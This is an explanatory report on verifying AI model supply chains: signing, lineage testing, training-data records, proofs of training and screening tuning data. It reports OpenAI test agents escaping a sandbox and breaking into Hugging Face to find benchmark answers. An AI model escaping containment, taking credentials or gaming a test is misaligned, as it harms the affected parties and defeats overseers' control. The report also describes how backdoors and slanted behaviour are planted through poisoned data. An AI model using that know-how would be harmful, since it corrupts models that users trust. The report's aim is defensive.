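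The deployer next computes a hash of the files it received and compares it with the hash the maker published. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint of a file, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. If the hashes match, the deployer has exactly the files the maker hashed. However, the published hash has to come from a trustworthy source. A hash shown beside the file on a hub will reveal a damaged download, but an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. The maker's own website is a better source, as are the deployer's records if it has downloaded the model before.

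A signature ties the hash to whoever produced it. A model usually consists of many files, so the signing software first hashes each one and lists the results in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. For files f₁ to fₙ, stored at paths p₁ to pₙ, the manifest is

M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))},

where H is the hash function. The maker signs M with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The verifier then hashes its own copies, and the check fails if any of them differs from the manifest. Templates (which set the format of the text a model receives) and configuration files need the same check as the weights, because changing them can also change how the model behaves.

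Hugging Face has offered signing for years. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers could sign their uploads with GPG keys, a long-established form of signature, but few did. This was probably because each developer had to look after a key indefinitely and signing slowed down uploads.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets a model's maker sign it without keeping a long-term key. The maker logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, and receives a short-lived certificate that links the account to a temporary key. The software signs the manifest with that key, and a public log records the event. To verify the model, the deployer runs a command that specifies the files, the signature, the expected identity and the identity provider, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF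 Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a common format for such signatures. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, and also works with ordinary key pairs and certificates.

### A valid signature from the wrong party

Suppose a developer called Larkfield releases a model from the account "larkfield" and signs it under that identity. Someone else downloads the model, fine-tunes it to add a backdoor, and uploads the result from a new account, "larkfield-models", signed under the new account's identity. The second signature is valid because the files match their manifest, the certificate is genuine and the public log contains the entry. A deployer that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept the backdoored model, while one that enters "larkfield" as the expected identity will get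 an error.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signed models under the uploader's account and displayed a "signed" status beside them. According to the article, users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account, but this is true only for users who know which account is Meta's. The experiment also had access rules to stop outsiders from signing on behalf of an organisation, but these don't prevent anyone from opening an account with a similar name. Someone still has to confirm that the account belongs to the company, for instance by following a link from the company's website.

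A deployer may also get a model from an honest third party rather than from its maker. Many people download a model in quantised form, which stores the weights at lower precision so that they fit on cheaper hardware. As Cesarano and Monperrus note, quantising a model creates a new file that usually keeps the old name, and it can change the model's answers. The maker's signature doesn't cover the new file, so the deployer is trusting whoever did the conversion. Deployers can instead download the signed original and convert it themselves. They can also check somebody else's conversion by repeating it and comparing the hashes, because quantisation can be made to produce the same file every time.

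Signatures are still uncommon. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The OpenSSF article says the NGC and Kaggle hubs have integrated the new format, but it also calls the Kaggle work an experiment. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the specification, says only that both hubs are "actively adopting" it. The main source of open-weight models, however, is Hugging Face. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues that found Hugging Face's provenance records widely incomplete and rarely signed.

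The signing tools are also new. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025, was still labelled "alpha", which normally means an early test version. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, published guidance with maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing, and the example it named was again NVIDIA. A deployer that picks an open-weight model today will probably find no signature and will have to rely on a hash and what the host says about the model.

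### The host's word and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They had escaped from a restricted test environment and were looking for the answers to a security benchmark called ExploitGym, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets, which let the agents run their code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

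There is no public evidence that the agents altered any hosted model or dataset. On 16 July, three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its published software was clean. It was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' data. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) later reported that the agents had accessed the content of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the benchmark, and that the breach affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

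This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the hub's defences would have stopped someone who wanted to tamper with a model. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents obtained write permissions and reached production clusters, a few source-code repositories and a secret object that held 136 keys. Write permission on an internal system doesn't necessarily extend to hosted models. Still, the damage was limited partly because the agents wanted benchmark answers. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was in a mode that only simulates the action. An intruder who wanted to replace a popular model's weights would presumably have been less careful.

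The finding also depends largely on Hugging Face's own investigation, although the company brought in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI separately arranged for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour, but not the integrity of the hub's files (OpenAI, 2026).

A deployer that recorded a model's hash before July can check the model for itself by downloading the same version again and comparing the hashes. Anyone who first downloaded the model later would need an earlier hash from the maker or another user. Signatures would also help, because an intruder in the hub's storage could replace a model and its displayed hash but could not sign the replacement as the maker without also getting into the maker's account.

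### What the right signature leaves open

A valid signature from the expected party shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the training data was sound. If Larkfield had unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents, it would still have signed the files, and the model would pass every check so far. A signature would expose a direct edit to the weights, such as one made with Microsoft's Lazarus technique, only if the edit was made after signing.

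Cesarano and Monperrus describe a harder case, in which an attacker breaks into a legitimate developer's training cluster and uses it to produce a model with a backdoor. The model can still carry a complete and valid chain of attestations (signed statements about how it was made), because the system that issues them is working as designed. Anyone who relies on the attestations is therefore trusting whoever vouches for the file rather than the file itself.

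With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes catch this kind of attack by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes, but that doesn't work for a trained model. Small differences in rounding and in the order of calculations accumulate over millions of training steps, so two untampered runs of the same procedure produce different weights. A mismatch doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training anyway.

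### Testing for an undeclared parent

A signature also doesn't show which base model the signer started from, unless the signer chooses to state it. This matters most when somebody discovers a fault upstream. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train many image generators. Its report recommended withdrawing the models trained on that data where feasible. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list them all.

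*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a statistical test that requires only sending prompts to a model and reading its output. The test works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a tuned model still agrees with its parent more often than with unrelated models.

To test whether a model g derives from a candidate parent f, they draw T short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation. ("To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".) They send each prompt to both models and compare only the first token of each reply. The similarity is

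μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same first token) / T.

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree fairly often. The researchers therefore also measure g's similarity to a set of control models, which are comparable models known not to be ancestors of g. For each control, they run a z-test, a standard test of whether the difference between two proportions is larger than chance would explain. They conclude that f is the parent only if g is significantly closer to f than to every control.

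A gap in agreement is stronger evidence when it is measured on more prompts. Suppose that g agrees with f on 45% of prompts and with the nearest control on 38%. With 100 prompts, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time if the true rates were equal (a p-value of about 0.16). With 1,000 prompts, the figure is below 0.1%. Comparing against more controls also makes it more likely that at least one gap arises by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues use a stricter threshold as the number of controls grows. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values has to be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05.

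They tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. Of the parent–child pairs it reported, 90–95% were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of all real pairs (recall).

The precision figure is easy to misread, because it depends on how many of the tested models really are derived from the candidate. If π is that share, r the recall and f the false positive rate (the share of unrelated models that the test wrongly flags), then

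precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

A test with a recall of 85% and, for illustration, a false positive rate of 7% has a precision of 92%, about what Nikolić and colleagues report, if half of the tested models are true descendants. But if a company checks all its models for a faulty parent and only 5% of them descend from it, precision falls to 39%, and most of the alarms are false. The results are best treated as a list of models to investigate.

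The test can also make systematic errors. Two medical models from different developers may give similar answers because they learned from similar texts, which can produce a false match. Heavy fine-tuning can erase a model's resemblance to its real parent. If one of the controls secretly descends from the same parent, g will resemble that control too, and the test may miss the relationship. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the maker is not trying to evade the test, for example by adding noise to the output. This assumption is a serious limitation when a company has a commercial reason to hide its base model.

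*Stemma* (July 2026) needs more access to the candidate parent but less to the suspect model. The tester must be able to read the scores that the parent assigns to each possible next token, but needs only ordinary text replies from the suspect. The method also aims to recognise a model under different deployment settings, which is closer to the situation of a service's customer. It allows for a provider that knows the general method, but not for one that knows the specific prompts.

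If the tester has both sets of weights, it can compare them directly. Separate training runs normally start from different random values, so a close match across billions of weights is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But a maker can rearrange a model's internal units without changing its answers, so a direct comparison can miss the match.

### Composer 2's undisclosed base

Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but the public learned this only after the release. If Anysphere had signed Composer 2, the signature would have been valid but would not have shown customers that the model was based on Kimi. Customers also had no file to check, because they used the model through Anysphere's own product.

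A lineage test might have worked, because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model and a suspicious customer could have run it and compared its output with Composer 2's. However, Composer 2 had gone through further training, which can weaken the resemblance, and Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any of the models on which Nikolić and colleagues measured their error rates. The customer would also have had to think of testing Kimi K2.5. If the real parent isn't among the candidates, the test should find no match, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the company trained its model from scratch.

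Apex, the model behind the support agent Fin, would be harder to test because its maker still hasn't named the base model. A retailer could list open-weight models of roughly the right size as candidates. But Nikolić and colleagues' test compares how models continue random text, while a support agent answers questions about orders and refunds, using instructions and documents that the retailer may not control. It would be easier to ask Fin's maker for the name under a confidentiality agreement. The name alone wouldn't reveal the training data, but it would let the retailer look up published tests of the base model and know whether a newly reported fault affected it.

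### Models without a file

A deployer that rents a model over the internet has no model files to hash, and the provider can replace the model at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions would be about as accurate as the later result. A company that had tuned its instructions and filters to the earlier model would have been using them with a model it had never tested.

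Cesarano and Monperrus add that customers had no earlier version to return to. This isn't true in general, since OpenAI has long offered dated versions of some of its models. A deployer should choose a dated version when there is one, but it can't check that the model has stayed the same, and providers eventually retire old versions. Once a version is retired, the deployer can restore its own instructions and filters but not the model it tested them with.

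A model's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same. The provider may quantise the model to save money, run it on different software, or send part of the traffic to another version. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend labelling every response with the version of every component that produced it, and watching for shifts in the responses over time. They say mainstream software for running models does neither. A deployer can at least record the model name the provider returns with each response.

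The deployer could also adapt the comparison from lineage testing by saving a model's replies to several hundred fixed prompts, with random variation turned off where the service allows it, and sending the same prompts again every week. If the weights and settings are the same, nearly all the replies should match. A few differences could come from a change of hardware, but a sharp drop in agreement would suggest that the provider had changed the model. The test wouldn't show whether the new model was worse, and it would miss a backdoor unless one of the prompts contained the trigger. The deployer depends on the provider's announcements for anything the prompts miss.

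## Obtain the record of the training data and test whether it is true

A deployer that knows which model it has can ask what data the model was trained on. Few suppliers will hand over the training data, but they may provide a record of where each dataset came from and what people did to it before training. A deployer can use the record to look for weak points before it commits to a model. If someone later finds a fault in a dataset or in a contractor's work, the deployer can also use the record to check whether the model is affected. A vague or false record is useless for either purpose, so the deployer also needs a way to check that the record is accurate and specific.

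### A record for one small dataset

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the signing example, tunes a support model on about 12,000 examples, some of them from Penrow, an invented contractor. The table shows a usable record of this data. Its last column is a rough judgement of whether a downstream firm could normally get the same information from a real supplier.

| Field | Larkfield's entry | Usually available downstream? |
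|---|---|---|
| Name and version | larkfield-support 1.3, with 11,790 examples | Sometimes |
| Source | 7,000 emails from two retailers, 3,000 conversations from Penrow, 2,400 from a language model | Only in general terms |
| Collector | Larkfield's data team; Penrow for its own conversations | No |
| Licence | Both retailers' contracts allow training; Penrow assigned its rights | No, unless the dataset is public |
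| Dates | Collection ran from 3 February to 27 March 2026 | Rarely |
| Transformations | Script 2.1 replaced names and addresses and dropped 610 near-duplicates | Only in general terms |
| Annotators | 14 Penrow workers, with a worker number on each example; guidelines version 4 | No |
| Generating model | Name, exact version and prompts | Sometimes the name |
| Approver | Head of data, 2 April 2026, after reading 400 examples | No |
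| Dataset hash | SHA-256 of the final file | No, unless the dataset is public |

Some of these entries can be checked against each other. The three sources add up to 12,400 examples, and removing the 610 duplicates leaves 11,790, which matches the size of the final file. Other entries help trace problems found later. If Penrow discovers in June that one worker had been pasting in text from an unknown website, Larkfield can find that worker's examples and the models it trained on them. The record should also name the model that generated examples because, as with Alpaca, that model's own training data indirectly shapes the examples it writes.

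The hash ties the other entries to one particular file. Without it, Larkfield could change the data and leave the record as it was. A customer can't recompute the hash without the data, but should still ask for the hash, because if Larkfield later has to show the file to an auditor or a court, the customer can tell whether it is the same one.

### Datasheets, cards and bills of materials

Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, the oldest of the common forms, in 2018. It lists questions for the creator about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, permitted uses and upkeep. A carefully completed datasheet would cover most of Larkfield's table, but the answers are free text, so a creator can describe the source as "various websites".

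Many model makers publish model cards, which are short documents mainly about a finished model's intended uses and performance. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the cards also state which data trained and tuned the model, where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it. System cards cover a whole product. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on capabilities, limits and safety tests, which show how the product behaves but reveal little about the data. People write all these documents by hand, and the format differs from firm to firm, so a company like Airbnb, with 13 models, could not easily search them for one faulty dataset.

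An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. Developers can write one in SPDX or CycloneDX, two formats that began as parts lists for ordinary software. SPDX 3.0 has a separate profile for datasets and can record that a model was "trained on" a given dataset. CycloneDX can list datasets as components and include a model card. Both formats let developers leave many of the fields empty.

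In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials. It adds to the general requirements for software, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, updated two months later in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 list has ten entries for each dataset, including its hash, licence and sensitivity. The provenance entry covers the data's origin and creator, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, and the method used to generate any synthetic examples.

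Unlike Larkfield's record, the G7 list does not include a date, version and approver for each dataset, although it includes a version and date for each model. The hash would show that two copies of a dataset differ, but not which came first or who accepted the change. The list also allows a link to a web page for some entries, such as the licence and the description of the training. A signature on the bill of materials covers the link but not the contents of the page, so a deployer should save a copy of the page.

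The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that a bill of materials does little for security until someone connects it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. A scanner can look up a software package in a public list of known flaws. To do the same for training data, somebody would have to maintain a list of faulty datasets.

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, mainly for outsiders such as copyright holders. The European Commission's template asks developers to list the large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and lets them describe much of the rest in general terms. That level of detail is reasonable for a publisher who wants to know whether a developer used its articles. But the 52 examples that slanted Alpaca could be in a dataset far too small for the summary to name.

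### How good the records are

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, the licence was missing for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. The licence is one of the easier fields to fill in, since the dataset's creator usually chooses and publishes it. The sites' records of annotators and cleaning steps are therefore probably no better, though the figures don't measure those.

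Model documentation has similar gaps. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that more than half of the repositories on Hugging Face, which had over 1.7 million models by mid-2025, have incomplete documentation. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) criticises model cards for "general and unverifiable claims" about training data, especially for fine-tuning and reinforcement training.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 indicators of disclosure about their flagship models of May 2025. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from a stricter test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine had stayed the same. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they had published before.

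Of the 34 indicators on the resources behind a model, twenty concern training data, and others cover computing power and cost. The average score was 9.2 out of 34. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three or less. Only one of the 34 items, the name of the computing provider, was public for a large majority of the companies. IBM scored all 34 points, so a commercial developer can evidently disclose this much.

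Developers that publish a model's weights don't necessarily document its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, but they averaged 30 on the full index. A company with a service like Airbnb's, which relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, can easily get the model's files but will have difficulty getting a record of its training data.

A company could score highly without telling deployers about a contractor's batch of 3,000 conversations, because many of the data indicators require only the five largest sources of a given kind, and the batch might not be among them. Companies also get credit for disclosures without any check that they are true. Wan, Klyman and colleagues had no access to the companies' training systems, and for six of the 13 companies they had to compile the answers from public documents.

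### Contractors and data vendors

A developer's record depends on what its own suppliers tell it. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) divides data vendors into content owners such as Getty Images, specialist firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Appen, and marketplaces such as Kaggle Datasets. The specialist firms are the most relevant to tuning data, because they hire the people who write and rate examples.

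*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) advises organisations to "Know Your Supplier", which includes checking that each vendor has suitable security controls. Most of the usual controls also apply to training data, but Sherman points out that access controls and encryption don't deal with poisoned examples. A contractor's worker who plants bad examples has permission to write them, and encryption protects those examples on their way to the developer just as it protects the rest of the data.

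Changing the instructions to annotators can also change the data without anyone touching the examples. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept confidential project documents for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing. No tampering is known, but an outsider who altered a set of guidelines could have caused hundreds of honest workers to produce slanted examples. Larkfield's record therefore includes the version of the guidelines, although a hash of them would be better.

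Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring developers and vendors above a certain size to disclose their datasets to an independent evaluator. This would avoid the main commercial objection, because only the evaluator, bound by a duty of confidence, would see the data, rather than every customer. Vendors may still resist, since their datasets are the product they sell. Until such a scheme exists, a developer can at least write the fields of the record into its contracts and have the vendor hash each batch before delivery, so that the developer can detect any change in transit.

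### Models whose data anyone can inspect

A few developers publish their training data along with the weights. The best-known example is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and published the means to reconstruct the dataset.

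With these models, an outsider can check the record directly. A retailer could search the tuning data for its own name, check the stated licence against the original source, or find out within hours whether a newly reported bad file was in the training set. The Allen Institute also offers a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word.

Access to training data doesn't mean that anyone has checked it. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens, which would be about three parts in a hundred million of the data behind Apertus. People can search a collection of that size for something they already suspect, but it is too large for them to read.

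A published dataset could also differ from the one the developer used. Outsiders can test this if the developer releases enough of the training history. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, and copies of the weights saved during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) used these files to test a method for checking a developer's claims. The paper calls the general problem "proof of training data". A developer must convince a verifier that certain weights came from training on a certain dataset, and a developer that names the wrong dataset should very probably be caught.

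### Committing to the data before training

The simplest step is for the developer to publish a hash of the dataset before training begins. This reveals nothing useful about the data, takes very little computation for a model of any size, and commits the developer to one file. Anyone who sees the file later can confirm that it existed on that date and hasn't changed. The hash alone doesn't show that the developer trained on that file.

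Choi and colleagues strengthen the commitment by making the training depend on the hash. In pretraining, software derives both the random starting weights and the random order of the examples from a number called the seed. They compute the seed s from the examples d₁ to dₐ:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, ∘ joins values together, and r is a random number that lets the developer run more than one experiment on the same data. Changing one letter in one example produces a different seed and therefore an unrelated order. If a developer trained on one dataset and later claimed to have used another, the order of the claimed data wouldn't fit the saved weights.

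This also blocks a known trick, in which a dishonest developer invents examples that push the weights step by step towards those of a model it already has. To design the examples, the developer must know the weights at each step. Those weights depend on the order of the examples, which the developer can't know until the examples are final. In fine-tuning, the starting weights come from the base model, so only the order can depend on the seed.

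### Replaying part of the training

For a fuller check, the developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the examples listed between that checkpoint and the next, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

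The verifier has to allow some tolerance for rounding differences. Let Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ be the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the stretch, and Ŵᵢ the verifier's own result. The error is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖),

the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved. Over a short stretch the rounding differences have little time to build up, so an honest transcript should give a small value.

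Replaying every stretch amounts to repeating the whole training run, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes of an earlier scheme. Choi and colleagues therefore add a cheaper test for the stretches that the verifier doesn't replay. A model's error on an example is unusually low just after it has trained on that example, and the effect then fades. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

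M(d, W) = average error on examples kept out of training − error on d.

If the transcript is accurate, M is on average highest at the first checkpoint after the stretch of training that contained d. Checking 1% of the examples this way and testing the data order together take about 1.3% of the computing power used for training. This figure is calculated by assuming that running a model takes a third as much computing power as training it, and it doesn't include any replay.

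The main experiments used GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, and the largest model tested was a Pythia model with 1 billion. The tests detected transcripts that joined two separate training runs, contained made-up checkpoints, or listed data that the run had skipped.

Undeclared extra data was harder to detect, because a verifier can't measure memorisation of examples it doesn't know about. When the researchers secretly added 5% of a different kind of text to one stretch, the weights moved suspiciously far, and a replay confirmed that something was wrong. Poisoning can involve far less data. One stretch of the GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens. Putting all 250 poisoned documents, or 420,000 tokens, into that stretch would add less than 0.1%, over fifty times less than the smallest addition in the experiment. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect backdoors.

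Replaying stretches at random wouldn't help much. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches, so replaying three would take about a sixth of the original training compute and have only a one-in-six chance of including the poisoned one. Even if it were included, the difference might be too small to notice.

Small tuning runs are a more promising use, because a verifier might be able to repeat the whole run. If undeclared examples had planted a backdoor, retraining on the declared data should produce a model without it, and the verifier could use that model instead of the supplier's. However, the order test requires the dataset to be complete before training starts, which rules out reinforcement training of the kind Fin's maker used. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the data, weights and code. Few developers would show all that to a customer, so in practice the verifier has to be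 an auditor the developer trusts.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and sign a statement identifying the program. If the training program hashes its data and includes the hash in the statement, a customer can compare that hash with the supplier's record without seeing the data. The customer then relies less on the developer's word and more on the processor's maker and whoever inspected the program.

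*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a signed statement about training should include: the dataset's version and hash, the code, the software environment, the settings, the hardware and the training logs, all linked to the hash of the finished model. It proposes signing the statements with Sigstore, which shows who made a claim but not whether it is true. Sealed hardware would add evidence that the hash came from the program that did the training. The work is a position paper and contains no measurements.

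*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) argues that sealed hardware alone can't settle a dispute about which data a developer used. This is true if the hardware's statement identifies only the program. The objection is weaker if the program hashes everything it reads, but somebody still has to inspect the code to check that it doesn't load more examples from elsewhere.

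It is uncertain how much this protection would slow the training of large models. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 chip on models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that it slowed most typical requests by less than 7%. But they tested only finished models. Training a large model involves constant traffic between many chips, and protecting that traffic could slow the process considerably more.

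### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. Akgül and colleagues describe a system for proving that a tuned model came from a known base model through training with declared settings on a committed dataset. Any customer could check the proof without an auditor or sealed hardware.

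The developer hashes each example together with notes on its source, licence and cleaning, then hashes these hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash, its root, commits the developer to every example and note. To show that an example belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals it with the hashes that connect it to the root, at most 14 for Larkfield's 11,790 examples.

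The tree is useful even without the rest of the proof. A customer could pick 60 examples at random and ask Larkfield to reveal only those. If 5% of the dataset came from an undeclared source, the sample would contain at least one such example about 95% of the time, though the customer would still have to recognise it.

For each training step, the developer proves that the examples came from the tree and that the weights changed according to the declared rule, then combines these proofs into one. The work is manageable because training changes only an adapter and leaves the base model fixed. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 (the rank sets its size) for that table has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

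Akgül and colleagues report that proving one step takes 17 to 31 seconds. They also report that anyone can check the final proof, which is 4 to 6 megabytes, in less than a fifth of a second. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 47 to 87 hours, although several machines could share the work. The proof requires simplified arithmetic, which makes the tuned model slightly worse at predicting text.

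These figures need independent confirmation. The paper's abstract gives neither the model's size nor the hardware, and the text includes long passages on unrelated subjects such as sensing people's movements through Wi-Fi. The results from an earlier system, Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, are less encouraging. Kaizen proves the training of all of a model's weights, and it needed about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. A proof of this kind for the pretraining of a large language model is therefore unlikely any time soon.

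A proof of fine-tuning also takes the base model as it is, including any backdoor from its pretraining.

### A true record of bad data

Like a simple hash check, these proofs can't detect bad examples that were already in the file when the developer approved it. If that file included 100 conversations, written by a Penrow worker, that teach the model to leak customers' addresses, Larkfield could still truthfully prove that it had trained on the approved file.

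The notes in the Merkle tree may also be false. If Penrow labelled the conversations as its staff's honest work under version 4 of the guidelines, the proof shows only that nobody has changed the label since. The zero-knowledge proof protects Larkfield's data by hiding the conversations, so customers who rely on it can't read them and notice that a label is false.

The proofs become more useful once somebody has found the bad examples. Larkfield can't swap in a clean file and claim to have used that one. Its customers can also identify every model whose proof refers to the same root, which nobody could do for the image generators trained on LAION-5B. But someone still has to find the bad examples, either by examining the data or by noticing faults in the model's behavior.

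## Screen the tuning data

Only a party that holds the training examples can screen them. If a third party tuned the model, the firm that tuned it and any contractor that wrote examples for it can do this. A deployer that does its own tuning can screen its own examples but not the data behind the base model. A retailer that buys a support service can only ask the supplier which checks it ran. Whoever has the files should start with the checks that take the least effort, because these leave fewer suspicious examples for the more demanding ones.

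### Limit who can add data, and remove copies

The holder should first restrict who can add or change examples, and log who made each addition. It can then limit each person's contribution, which should be set as a number of examples rather than a share of the dataset, because the number an attack needs barely grows with the dataset. In the invented record of Larkfield's support data, Penrow's 14 workers wrote 3,000 conversations, about 214 each. Boisvert and colleagues planted a reliable data leak in a customer-service agent with 100 examples, so on those figures any one of the 14 workers could have done it alone. A limit of 50 each would prevent that, but Penrow would need 60 workers to write the same number of conversations, and it would be cheaper to read a sample of each worker's output.

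The next step is to remove duplicates, including near-duplicates that differ by only a few words. Each copy of an example moves the weights again, so a bad example uploaded fifty times has far more effect than one uploaded once.

Deduplication does little against examples written to differ from one another. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied requests about Joe Biden, few of which would count as duplicates. Deduplication would have helped more in the web experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, who made their bad examples by copying clean ones, then altering the page and the agent's action. A tool that groups near-identical inputs would put each bad copy beside its original and show that their actions differ, but it would find no such pairs if the attacker wrote new pages. The holder should list pairs with different actions before deleting anything, since automatic deletion might keep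 the bad copy.

### Compare each source with what it should contain

A source can look odd as a whole even when its individual examples don't. The holder can count the subjects, words, languages and answer lengths in each source and compare the counts with those from an earlier delivery or a trusted dataset of the same kind.

This check would probably have exposed the attack on Alpaca. According to Yan and colleagues, only seven of the roughly 52,000 clean instructions mentioned Biden. Adding 52 more would raise the count to about 59, more than eight times the original number. A reviewer who saw that jump would know which examples to read. The check works less well for a subject that is already common in the data, such as refunds in a set of support emails.

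Software can run the same comparison word by word. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that flags examples containing unusually frequent words compared with a reference dataset. On a known backdoor dataset whose trigger was a made-up word, the filter found every bad example and flagged no clean ones. On a clean dataset of the paper's own, it wrongly flagged 3.6% of the examples.

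If the data turns out to be slanted on a subject, adding clean examples on that subject can weaken the effect. In a test by Yan and colleagues, bad examples about Biden made up 0.5% of the data. Adding clean examples about Biden equal to 1% of the data cut the share of negative answers from 44.5% to 13%. The finding that more clean data gives little protection concerned clean data in general, not examples chosen for the slanted subject. But a developer can't prepare balanced examples on every subject someone might want to slant.

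### Score each example with a language model

The holder can also have a language model grade every example, then discard those with low grades. Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5, using a prompt and threshold that other researchers had designed to improve Alpaca's data. They reasoned that a slanted answer fits its request poorly because the example doesn't include the hidden instruction that would explain the slant.

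Each dataset started with 52,002 examples, 520 of them bad. The table calculates how many bad examples were left after filtering from the reported size of the filtered dataset and the reported share of bad examples in it. The error rates were not reported.

| Planted behaviour | Bad examples left | Bad examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Biden | 106 | 80% |
| Positive about abortion | 83 | 84% |
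| Negative about abortion | 64 | 88% |
| Negative about Biden | 14 | 97% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 98% |
| Fixed line in Python programs | 6 | 99% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | over 99% |

These recall figures are high, but in every case the filter also discarded about 82% of the clean examples. For the positive slant on Biden, it removed a slightly larger share of the clean examples than of the bad ones, so the proportion of bad examples rose from 1% to 1.14%. Deleting examples at random would have worked about as well, apparently because praise for a politician looks like an ordinary good answer.

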